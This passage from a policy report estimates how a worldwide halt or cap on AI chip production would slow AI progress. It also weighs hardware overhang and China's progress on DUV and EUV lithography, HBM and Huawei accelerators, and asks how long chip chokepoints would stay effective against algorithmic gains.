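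There is little evidence on how often chips fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. The true rate was probably lower, since a restart or a repair fixes many faults. Large training runs also work chips very hard, so chips in lighter use may fail less often.

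How quickly newer chips replace older ones is a poor guide to how quickly chips fail. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips by around four years after their introduction. Their share falls mainly because Nvidia sells so many newer chips, which it would not do during a production stop. Owners could also repair servers with parts from broken ones.

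With g = 5 and a = 3, the delay would rise from 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold if the stock of chips shrank by 9 per cent a year, and to 3.1-fold if it shrank by 20 per cent. Owners would have to lose two-thirds of their chips every year to cancel out algorithmic progress at even its slowest estimated rate.

The next table applies each of these changes separately to a capability that would arrive in three years without a stop. Training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, except where the table gives another rate.

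| Assumption | Years to arrive if algorithms improve 3× a year | If they improve 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Developers maintain normal growth for a year by moving chips | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Algorithmic progress slows to half its pace | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| A fifth of the stock drops out each year | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Training compute would have grown only 2.6× a year | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Governments cap output at the 2026 level instead of stopping it | 6.0 | 3.9 |

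Of the factors in this table, the link between experiments and algorithms affects the delay most and is the least studied. A stop delays a capability three years away by little more than a year if algorithms improve quickly and don't depend on new chips, but by more than a decade if they improve slowly and depend on new chips.

The bottom row is relevant to the choice between a cap and a complete stop. At the growth rate above, chipmakers would add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If they added the same amount every year after that, and training compute grew at the same rate as the stock of chips, the delay would be two-thirds to three-quarters as long as under a complete stop. A cap would slow the frontier developers even less than the table suggests if they bought a growing share of the new chips, as Sastry and colleagues' account of a quota implies they might.

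### The argument that chip policy matters less than it seems

Some sceptics think that control over chip production has little influence on how AI develops, whether progress is fast or slow. They argue that if AI becomes transformative within a few years, it is too late for chip policy to matter, because where the chips will be by 2028 is already settled, and policies on building fabs and power stations take effect over the next decade, not before 2028.

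The sceptics expect that if progress is gradual, and AI adds perhaps 1 to 5 percentage points to annual economic growth by 2030, the technology will spread everywhere before any country gains a decisive lead. Chips would go wherever people could earn the most from them. A ban would raise the price of chips without stopping the trade, and smuggling would continue as long as it was very profitable. In this view, the countries that make the best use of AI models would gain the most, regardless of where the chips are made.

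Critics of this argument say that many forecasts fall between these two cases. Restrictions on chips can affect AI models within about two years, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment within about five, so a policy adopted in 2025 could matter from 2027 or 2030. Critics also dispute the comparison with ordinary commodities, arguing that no other product depends on so few suppliers with such scarce skills. A country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival had equally good models.

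The sceptics now accept that export controls on chips probably matter, that Chinese companies can't easily make up for them by renting chips, and that buyers care where a chip comes from because they fear back doors. They still doubt that policies on where chips are made will have much effect, and they think controls on chipmaking equipment are too slow for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030. They also think a contest over hardware could damage the cooperation needed to keep AI under control.

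The dispute is mostly about which country gets the chips, and much of the sceptics' case doesn't apply to a worldwide stop. Opening a fab takes years, but a government can halt production at an existing one within months. Smuggling moves chips to the highest bidder without adding to the total. The sceptics' point about timing does apply to a limit on EUV machines, because the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and would be much larger by the time the limit had any effect.

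### Hardware overhang

A common objection to pausing AI development is that it could lead to a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. If developers stopped training larger models but factories went on making chips, computing power would build up, which AI researchers call a hardware overhang. The first developer to resume could then train a far larger model than any before, and society would have to adjust in months to changes that would otherwise have taken years.

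A reader of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, commented that an overhang is unlikely where progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, because pausing that research pauses everything. For AI, the limit may instead be compute, which would keep getting cheaper whether or not developers paused their frontier models.

A production stop avoids this problem because it limits the supply of new chips while letting developers keep using the ones they have. Capabilities would keep improving in small steps, and no large reserve of unused chips would build up. The table shows the difference after three years, assuming that the hardware stock would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 each year and that algorithms improve threefold each year.

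| Policy, in force for three years | Growth in the stock of chips | Algorithmic gains not yet used in frontier training | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs, keep making chips | 18× | 27× | Up to about 475× |
| Stop making chips, keep training | None | None | None at first |
| Stop both | None | 27× | Up to 27× |

The first figure in the last column is an upper limit. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, so chipmakers would sell fewer of them. Most of the chips would also be serving users when the ban ended, and developers would need time to free them. If the ban covered experiments too, algorithms would improve more slowly. Even a much smaller jump would be hard to manage, which gives anyone who wants to stop training a good reason to stop production as well.

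A production stop can create a backlog at earlier stages of the supply chain. Nvidia and its competitors could keep designing chips that nobody was yet allowed to make. Epoch reports that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a dollar spent after three years might buy 2.2 times as much computing power as before. If ASML kept delivering machines for phone and PC chips, TSMC would also have more capacity than at the start of the stop that it could switch to AI chips.

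Production would therefore recover sooner than the old growth rate, though it would still take time. Even if factories resumed at the 2026 level of about 32 million H100-equivalents a year, they would need more than a year and a half to double a stock of 52 million. Chips designed during the stop could shorten this considerably. Governments could reduce the surge after the stop by setting a low quota at first and raising it each year, as advocates of the hardware moratorium propose, and by limiting new EUV machines during the stop.

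The five largest labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, so any one of them could in principle gather far more chips than it has now, even after production stopped. A production stop would also not prevent a jump in AI capabilities from a new algorithm.

### A slowdown, unless governments also limit training

A production stop alone would count as an AI pause only if the term includes slowdowns, because developers could keep building more capable systems throughout. The best-supported estimate, which extends past trends, is that progress would take 1.4 to 2.5 times as long. The delay could be longer if algorithms need more and more chips, or shorter if AI systems take over the research.

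The stop would also restrain the leaders more than those trying to catch up. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in a little over four years. At 60-fold a year, the same reduction would take just over one year. The number of companies able to reach today's frontier would therefore keep growing even without new chips.

To halt progress at the frontier, governments would have to limit training on the chips already in service, as the MIRI draft does, and eventually limit research into better algorithms. A production stop could take effect while governments negotiated those rules, and it would keep the stock of chips that inspectors had to monitor from growing 2.6-fold each year.

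## How long the bottlenecks will last

A production limit works only while nobody outside its reach can make the same parts. China is working hardest to make those parts itself, and its companies often announce breakthroughs, which can refer to any of three stages. In a demonstration, a machine or chip works in a laboratory. In first production, a factory delivers a few units to customers, often with poor yields. In volume production, a factory reliably makes large numbers every month. A limit loses much of its force only when a producer outside it reaches volume production.

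Years can pass between an announcement and volume production. In August 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a claim that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was mass-producing an older generation of HBM. In November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

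### Lithography machines

Chinese chipmakers print their most advanced chips on DUV machines from ASML. But The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known Chinese state-owned company, had begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130.

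The Chinese machines need more testing, and the anonymous source for the report said they were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. UBS expects China to make DUV machines in volume within two to five years, according to CNews' *Инвесторы*.

If ASML stopped selling and servicing equipment in China, even a few lithography machines would help SMIC keep some production going. But advanced chips need repeated exposures. If a layer needs four exposures, 20 machines can do only as much as five that print the layer in one.

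China's EUV machine is still at the demonstration stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype that could generate EUV light. The prototype hadn't made any chips by August 2026, according to James. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, later confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*.

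A light source from the start-up Langdao Silex, also known as Landau Flint, drew attention in October 2026. Its stated power is just over 15 watts, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*, while commercial machines need hundreds of watts. If speed depended only on power, a machine that printed 200 wafers an hour with a 300-watt source would print about ten with a 15-watt one. The company also claims more than 100 hours (about four days) of continuous operation, but fabs run all year. Its staff thought series production was three to five years away. A complete machine would also need extremely precise mirrors and a stage to position the wafer.

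The publicity may have other purposes. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thinks China may want to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-backed projects have to show results and attract more funding. Ahn also says that China announced a DUV machine some years ago, and he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

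UBS expects China to be without its own EUV machines for about ten years and compares China's current lithography to ASML's in 2004. People close to the Chinese project told Reuters in 2025 that the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that 2030 was more realistic. Both forecasts could be right, since a prototype can make a few chips years before a company can sell reliable machines. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in mass production until 2019. China knows that the method works and has reportedly hired former ASML engineers, but it has to manage without Zeiss's mirrors.

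### Processors without EUV

SMIC already makes advanced processors in volume with DUV and repeated patterning. CXMT, which also relies on repeated patterning, claims a half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres in its newest memory chips.

The extra steps cause defects, and large chips suffer most because each one covers more of the wafer. A simple model of yield is:

share of chips that work = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of chips measuring 400 square millimetres would work, but only 26 per cent of chips measuring 665 square millimetres. If repeated exposures doubled the number of defects, the shares would fall to 20 and 7 per cent.

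These defect rates are invented, but the areas are those of real Huawei processors. Epoch AI reports that each processor in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, measured about 665 square millimetres. The 2026 model, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has two processors of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should raise that density by about 20 per cent. TSMC is also improving, so Epoch expects it to keep a twofold lead through 2030.

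SMIC may nevertheless have enough capacity to make many more accelerators than China now makes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that at most 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors a month. Chinese chipmakers plan to expand from about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. That would require growth of about 75 per cent a year and a great deal of equipment, much of which still comes from abroad.

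### High-bandwidth memory

The shortage of HBM still limits China's output more than the shortage of processors does. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, to several Chinese accelerator designers. In October it planned to start limited production within two months, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like the generation before HBM3E.

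If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 per cent, it would get 2.8 times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the market leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

HBM will probably stop being a chokepoint for China before EUV does, because a company can make useful HBM without the newest lithography. CXMT has three working fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and its expansion plans could take the total past 600,000. It is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai. The worldwide memory shortage has made CXMT rich, and it earned a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But the shortage also makes ordinary memory very profitable, so CXMT would lose money by moving wafers to HBM unless the government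 made up the difference.

Huawei has found a partial way around the shortage. The Ascend 950PR, a version of its 2026 accelerator, probably uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Epoch infers this from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory seems too far from the processors to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM but won't say who makes it. The memory moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, a later version with conventional HBM. The 950PR is therefore better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer, which needs more data from memory.

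| Component | China's position in late 2026 | When volume production might come |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | First production | 2028 to 2031, on UBS's forecast |
| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | Around 2036 or later, on UBS's forecast |
| Advanced processors | Volume production with DUV, at poor yields | Already reached |
| HBM3E | First production | 2027 or 2028, if yields improve |

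### What China's output would mean if everyone else stopped

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million far more powerful ones. Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Much of Huawei's output also relies on foreign memory. The chip numbers in the table are Epoch's estimates. The computing power figures come from counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100, roughly as Epoch does, and assigning the rest of the 880,000 to the 910C.

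| Huawei accelerator | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, probably not conventional HBM | 375,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 345,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If a worldwide halt then ended the supply of smuggled HBM, Huawei could make only about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year at its present level. This figure is based on performance on paper, by which a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100. But researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

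Huawei shipped about half of the 1.65 million accelerator cards that Chinese companies shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. China's total output may therefore be well above Huawei's, although some of Huawei's rivals have relied on foreign foundries. Leaving out these rivals makes the estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents too low for China as a whole, but the foreign memory makes it too high, so it is a reasonable starting figure.

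If everyone else stopped production at the end of 2026, that output would add 1.7 per cent a year to a world stock of about 52 million H100-equivalents. In the first year, a halt without China would therefore stop nearly all growth in the world's stock. But China's output would probably grow. Suppose China starts with 3 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly Epoch's estimates for 2025 plus Huawei's output in 2026. Suppose also that China keeps all its new accelerators and that no old ones are retired anywhere.

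| China's annual output after 2026 | Total made in 2027–2030 | China's share of world stock at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 880,000 | 3.5 million | 12% |
| Grows by half each year | 10.7 million | 22% |
| Doubles each year | 26.4 million | 38% |

China would start with about 6 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips. If its output doubled every year, it would have about 29 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The United States would have about 37 million if it holds 72 per cent of the stock when production stops. It would be very unlikely to accept such a small lead, so a halt without China might last only a few years. If China's output didn't grow, the American lead would last much longer.

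Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. If a halt stopped Nvidia's production, the number of chips Huawei could make would matter more than that percentage. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5 times a year without a halt, 1 per cent of it in 2028 would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than ten times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026, and enough for 14 training clusters of 100,000 accelerators, the number *If Anyone Builds It* says a cutting-edge model needs.

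Forecasts of Chinese supply differ widely. The research firm Bernstein expects domestic production capacity for AI chips to exceed China's total demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because Chinese demand is much smaller than Nvidia's worldwide sales and a surplus of processors would still need memory. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that capacity would be the main problem from 2026 to 2028 but that the problem should ease considerably within five years, UDN reports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia currently has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

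### More computing power without smaller transistors

Huawei is also trying to improve its chips without shrinking their transistors. Its approach, which it calls the "tau law", is to shorten the time signals take to travel within and between chips. Its main technique, LogicFolding, stacks layers of transistors vertically so that more fit into the same area. The Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, released in October 2026, uses it. Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a conventional 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

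Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend accelerator with LogicFolding until 2030. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the models due in 2028 and 2029 will have a new "Tao architecture", but doesn't specify whether this includes stacked processors. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack processors too, in 2028, using much denser layers from TSMC. Its chip could then have almost four times as many transistors per unit area as Huawei's.

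Stacking layers of transistors does little to increase the computing power a chipmaker gets from each wafer, because two layers take twice as much silicon as one. Stacking also makes heat harder to remove, but it could help Huawei get more computing power from each scarce HBM stack. Epoch estimates that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power as Huawei from a gigabyte of memory in 2026 and will get nine times as much in 2028, so Huawei has plenty of room to improve.

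Until then, Huawei's gains will come mostly from packaging more silicon together and connecting more accelerators. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Linking more accelerators helps with models too large for a few chips, but each one still needs processors and memory.

### New suppliers outside China

Chip production is also spreading to the United States and among its allies. TSMC began mass production in Arizona in late 2024 and later raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, including packaging plants. Samsung is building an advanced fab in Texas and has a $16.5 billion contract to make chips there for Tesla. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025. In Japan, the state-backed company Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre transistors that year and aimed to start mass production in 2027.

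Ansari warns that export controls will weaken if advanced chipmaking spreads beyond TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC's Arizona fabs give the United States a source of processors that Taiwan can't shut down by closing the fabs on its territory, though they don't add another company. Once Arizona can also package accelerators in quantity, halting packaging would require American as well as Taiwanese consent. Rapidus would add another company and another government, Japan's, to those that must agree to stop leading-edge production.

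All of these fabs need ASML's EUV machines. The American start-up Substrate wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator instead, and the Japanese company Canon sells a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer. Another American start-up, xLight, is developing a more powerful light source but intends it for ASML's machines, so its success could strengthen ASML's position. None of the three yet offers chipmakers a proven replacement for EUV in making advanced processors.

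These companies would weaken one government's control of a chokepoint more than a coalition's. If Substrate succeeded, the Netherlands could no longer block new advanced fabs on its own, but the United States could still regulate Substrate.

### Whether controls hasten independence

China wanted its own chip industry before US restrictions began. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, four years before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. But several of the companies now trying to replace foreign equipment were founded after the restrictions began. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, ten months after the United States extended its controls to the whole industry, and Langdao Silex in 2024.

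The controls also sent customers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of China's accelerator market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 model to Ascend chips. UDN reports that Chinese regulators also privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor.

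But controls also deprive Chinese companies of the equipment and parts they need to catch up. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that the controls had slowed China's most advanced work in the short term, but that state funding meant its chipmakers did not have to earn a return. The economist Geoffrey Williams went further, saying the time when Western governments could stop China was "long gone". His claim is hard to reconcile with UBS's ten-year forecast for EUV.

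Some of the evidence that export controls have boosted China's chip industry is weaker than it looks. CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as 2024, before or around the time the United States restricted HBM exports that December, and it had already ordered HBM equipment from American and Japanese suppliers. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 per cent in the second, which CNews cites as a sign of growing self-sufficiency, but it rose to 23 per cent in the third. The controls have probably slowed China so far while making it more determined to replace foreign suppliers, so they could speed up its progress in the long term.

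A global production cap would add to this incentive if China stayed outside it. Current controls protect Chinese companies' home market, which Morgan Stanley estimates could be worth $67 billion by 2030. A cap on everyone else would also let them sell to the rest of the world, where buyers already spend far more. India or the Gulf states might invest in chipmaking for the same reason. But China already has strong motives and plenty of money, and motives and money can't quickly raise HBM yields or produce an EUV mirror. So the extra incentive would probably speed up factory building more than the hardest engineering.

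If China joined the cap, its companies couldn't profit from everyone else's restraint. Its government would also have less reason to fear that rivals were getting chips it couldn't buy. It might still develop EUV machines in case the agreement collapsed, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts equipment as well as chips.

### The case for keeping the supply chain concentrated

Peter Barnett of MIRI argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should keep chip production concentrated now, even if they don't yet want to restrain AI, so that they can act if they later decide it has become too dangerous. His plan for restraint, based on the MIRI draft treaty, relies on inspectors being able to follow new chips from a few known factories.

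Barnett rates the loss of this ability as difficult to reverse, because a country that has learned to make chips can't easily unlearn how. The loss would also make other problems worse. If algorithms improved enough for a small cluster to train a dangerous model, chips from an unmonitored factory would matter far more.

He doesn't think anyone can identify the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which future model will be dangerous, so governments that wait for a clear warning may act too late. At a minimum, he wants governments to allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept inspections later. He thinks a way to make chips without huge factories is unlikely to emerge soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

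Barnett believes these measures would have relatively small downsides today. This is plausible for equipment controls, because many already exist. A broader effort to keep production where it is now would have larger downsides, because the world would remain dependent on Taiwan, where an earthquake or a war could stop most production of AI processors. Barnett's minimum condition avoids much of this problem, since it would allow TSMC to build in Arizona or Rapidus in Japan if the US and Japanese governments were likely to cooperate.

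China is the difficult case because Barnett expects a future agreement to centre on the United States and China, but restricting equipment treats China as a country that might not comply. The restrictions could make China less willing to sign and give it more reason to build its own supply chain. Relaxing them in return for inspections might help persuade China to join, but it would give up leverage that would be hard to recover if China later left.

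### New suppliers against falling compute needs

A limit on chips can become less effective because new suppliers appear or because developers need fewer chips. The table compares how soon each might happen, starting from the end of 2026. It applies the slowest and fastest estimates of algorithmic progress from the previous section to a model that needs 100,000 accelerators today.

| Years from now | What China might have by then | Accelerators needed if algorithms improve 3× a year | If they improve 60× a year |
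|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | HBM in volume | About 11,000 | About 30 |
| 5 | Its own immersion DUV machines in volume | About 400 | Fewer than one |
| 10 | Its own EUV machines | About two | Fewer than one |

Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a model of today's standard would need only about two accelerators by the time UBS expects China to have EUV machines. These trends may not last ten years, and the entries below one accelerator mainly show that the fastest rate can't continue for long. A production stop might slow research too. But if algorithms improved at a quarter of the slowest estimated rate, the model would still need only 6,400 accelerators after ten years.

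Governments may worry more about a future model that would take 100 times as much compute, or 10 million of today's accelerators. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the requirement would fall to 100,000 accelerators in a little over four years and to about 170 in ten. The leverage would last longer for such a model, but better algorithms would still probably end it before Chinese EUV machines did.

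For the next few years the comparison is closer, at least for China. Its accelerator output would have to triple every year to matter as much as algorithmic progress does at the slowest estimated rate. Its planned wafer expansion is much slower. But the estimates above for accelerators with Chinese HBM, 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028, imply that output would more than triple each year from a very small base. If CXMT succeeds, China could escape a limit on foreign HBM by about 2028. For a country with no chip industry, the limit would weaken mainly as algorithms improved and the country gathered enough existing chips.

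The two trends also reinforce each other. A Chinese accelerator with half the power of an H100 is a poor substitute when a model needs 100,000 H100s, but a good one when it needs 1,000. China could therefore make a production limit ineffective without matching TSMC or ASML.

*The Closing Window* rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and harder to reverse than the spread of chipmaking. Governments can close a chip factory or stop the servicing of its machines, but they can't make researchers forget a better training method. Limits on chip production could therefore stop working before more precise controls are ready. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall at least 400-fold in that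 time.
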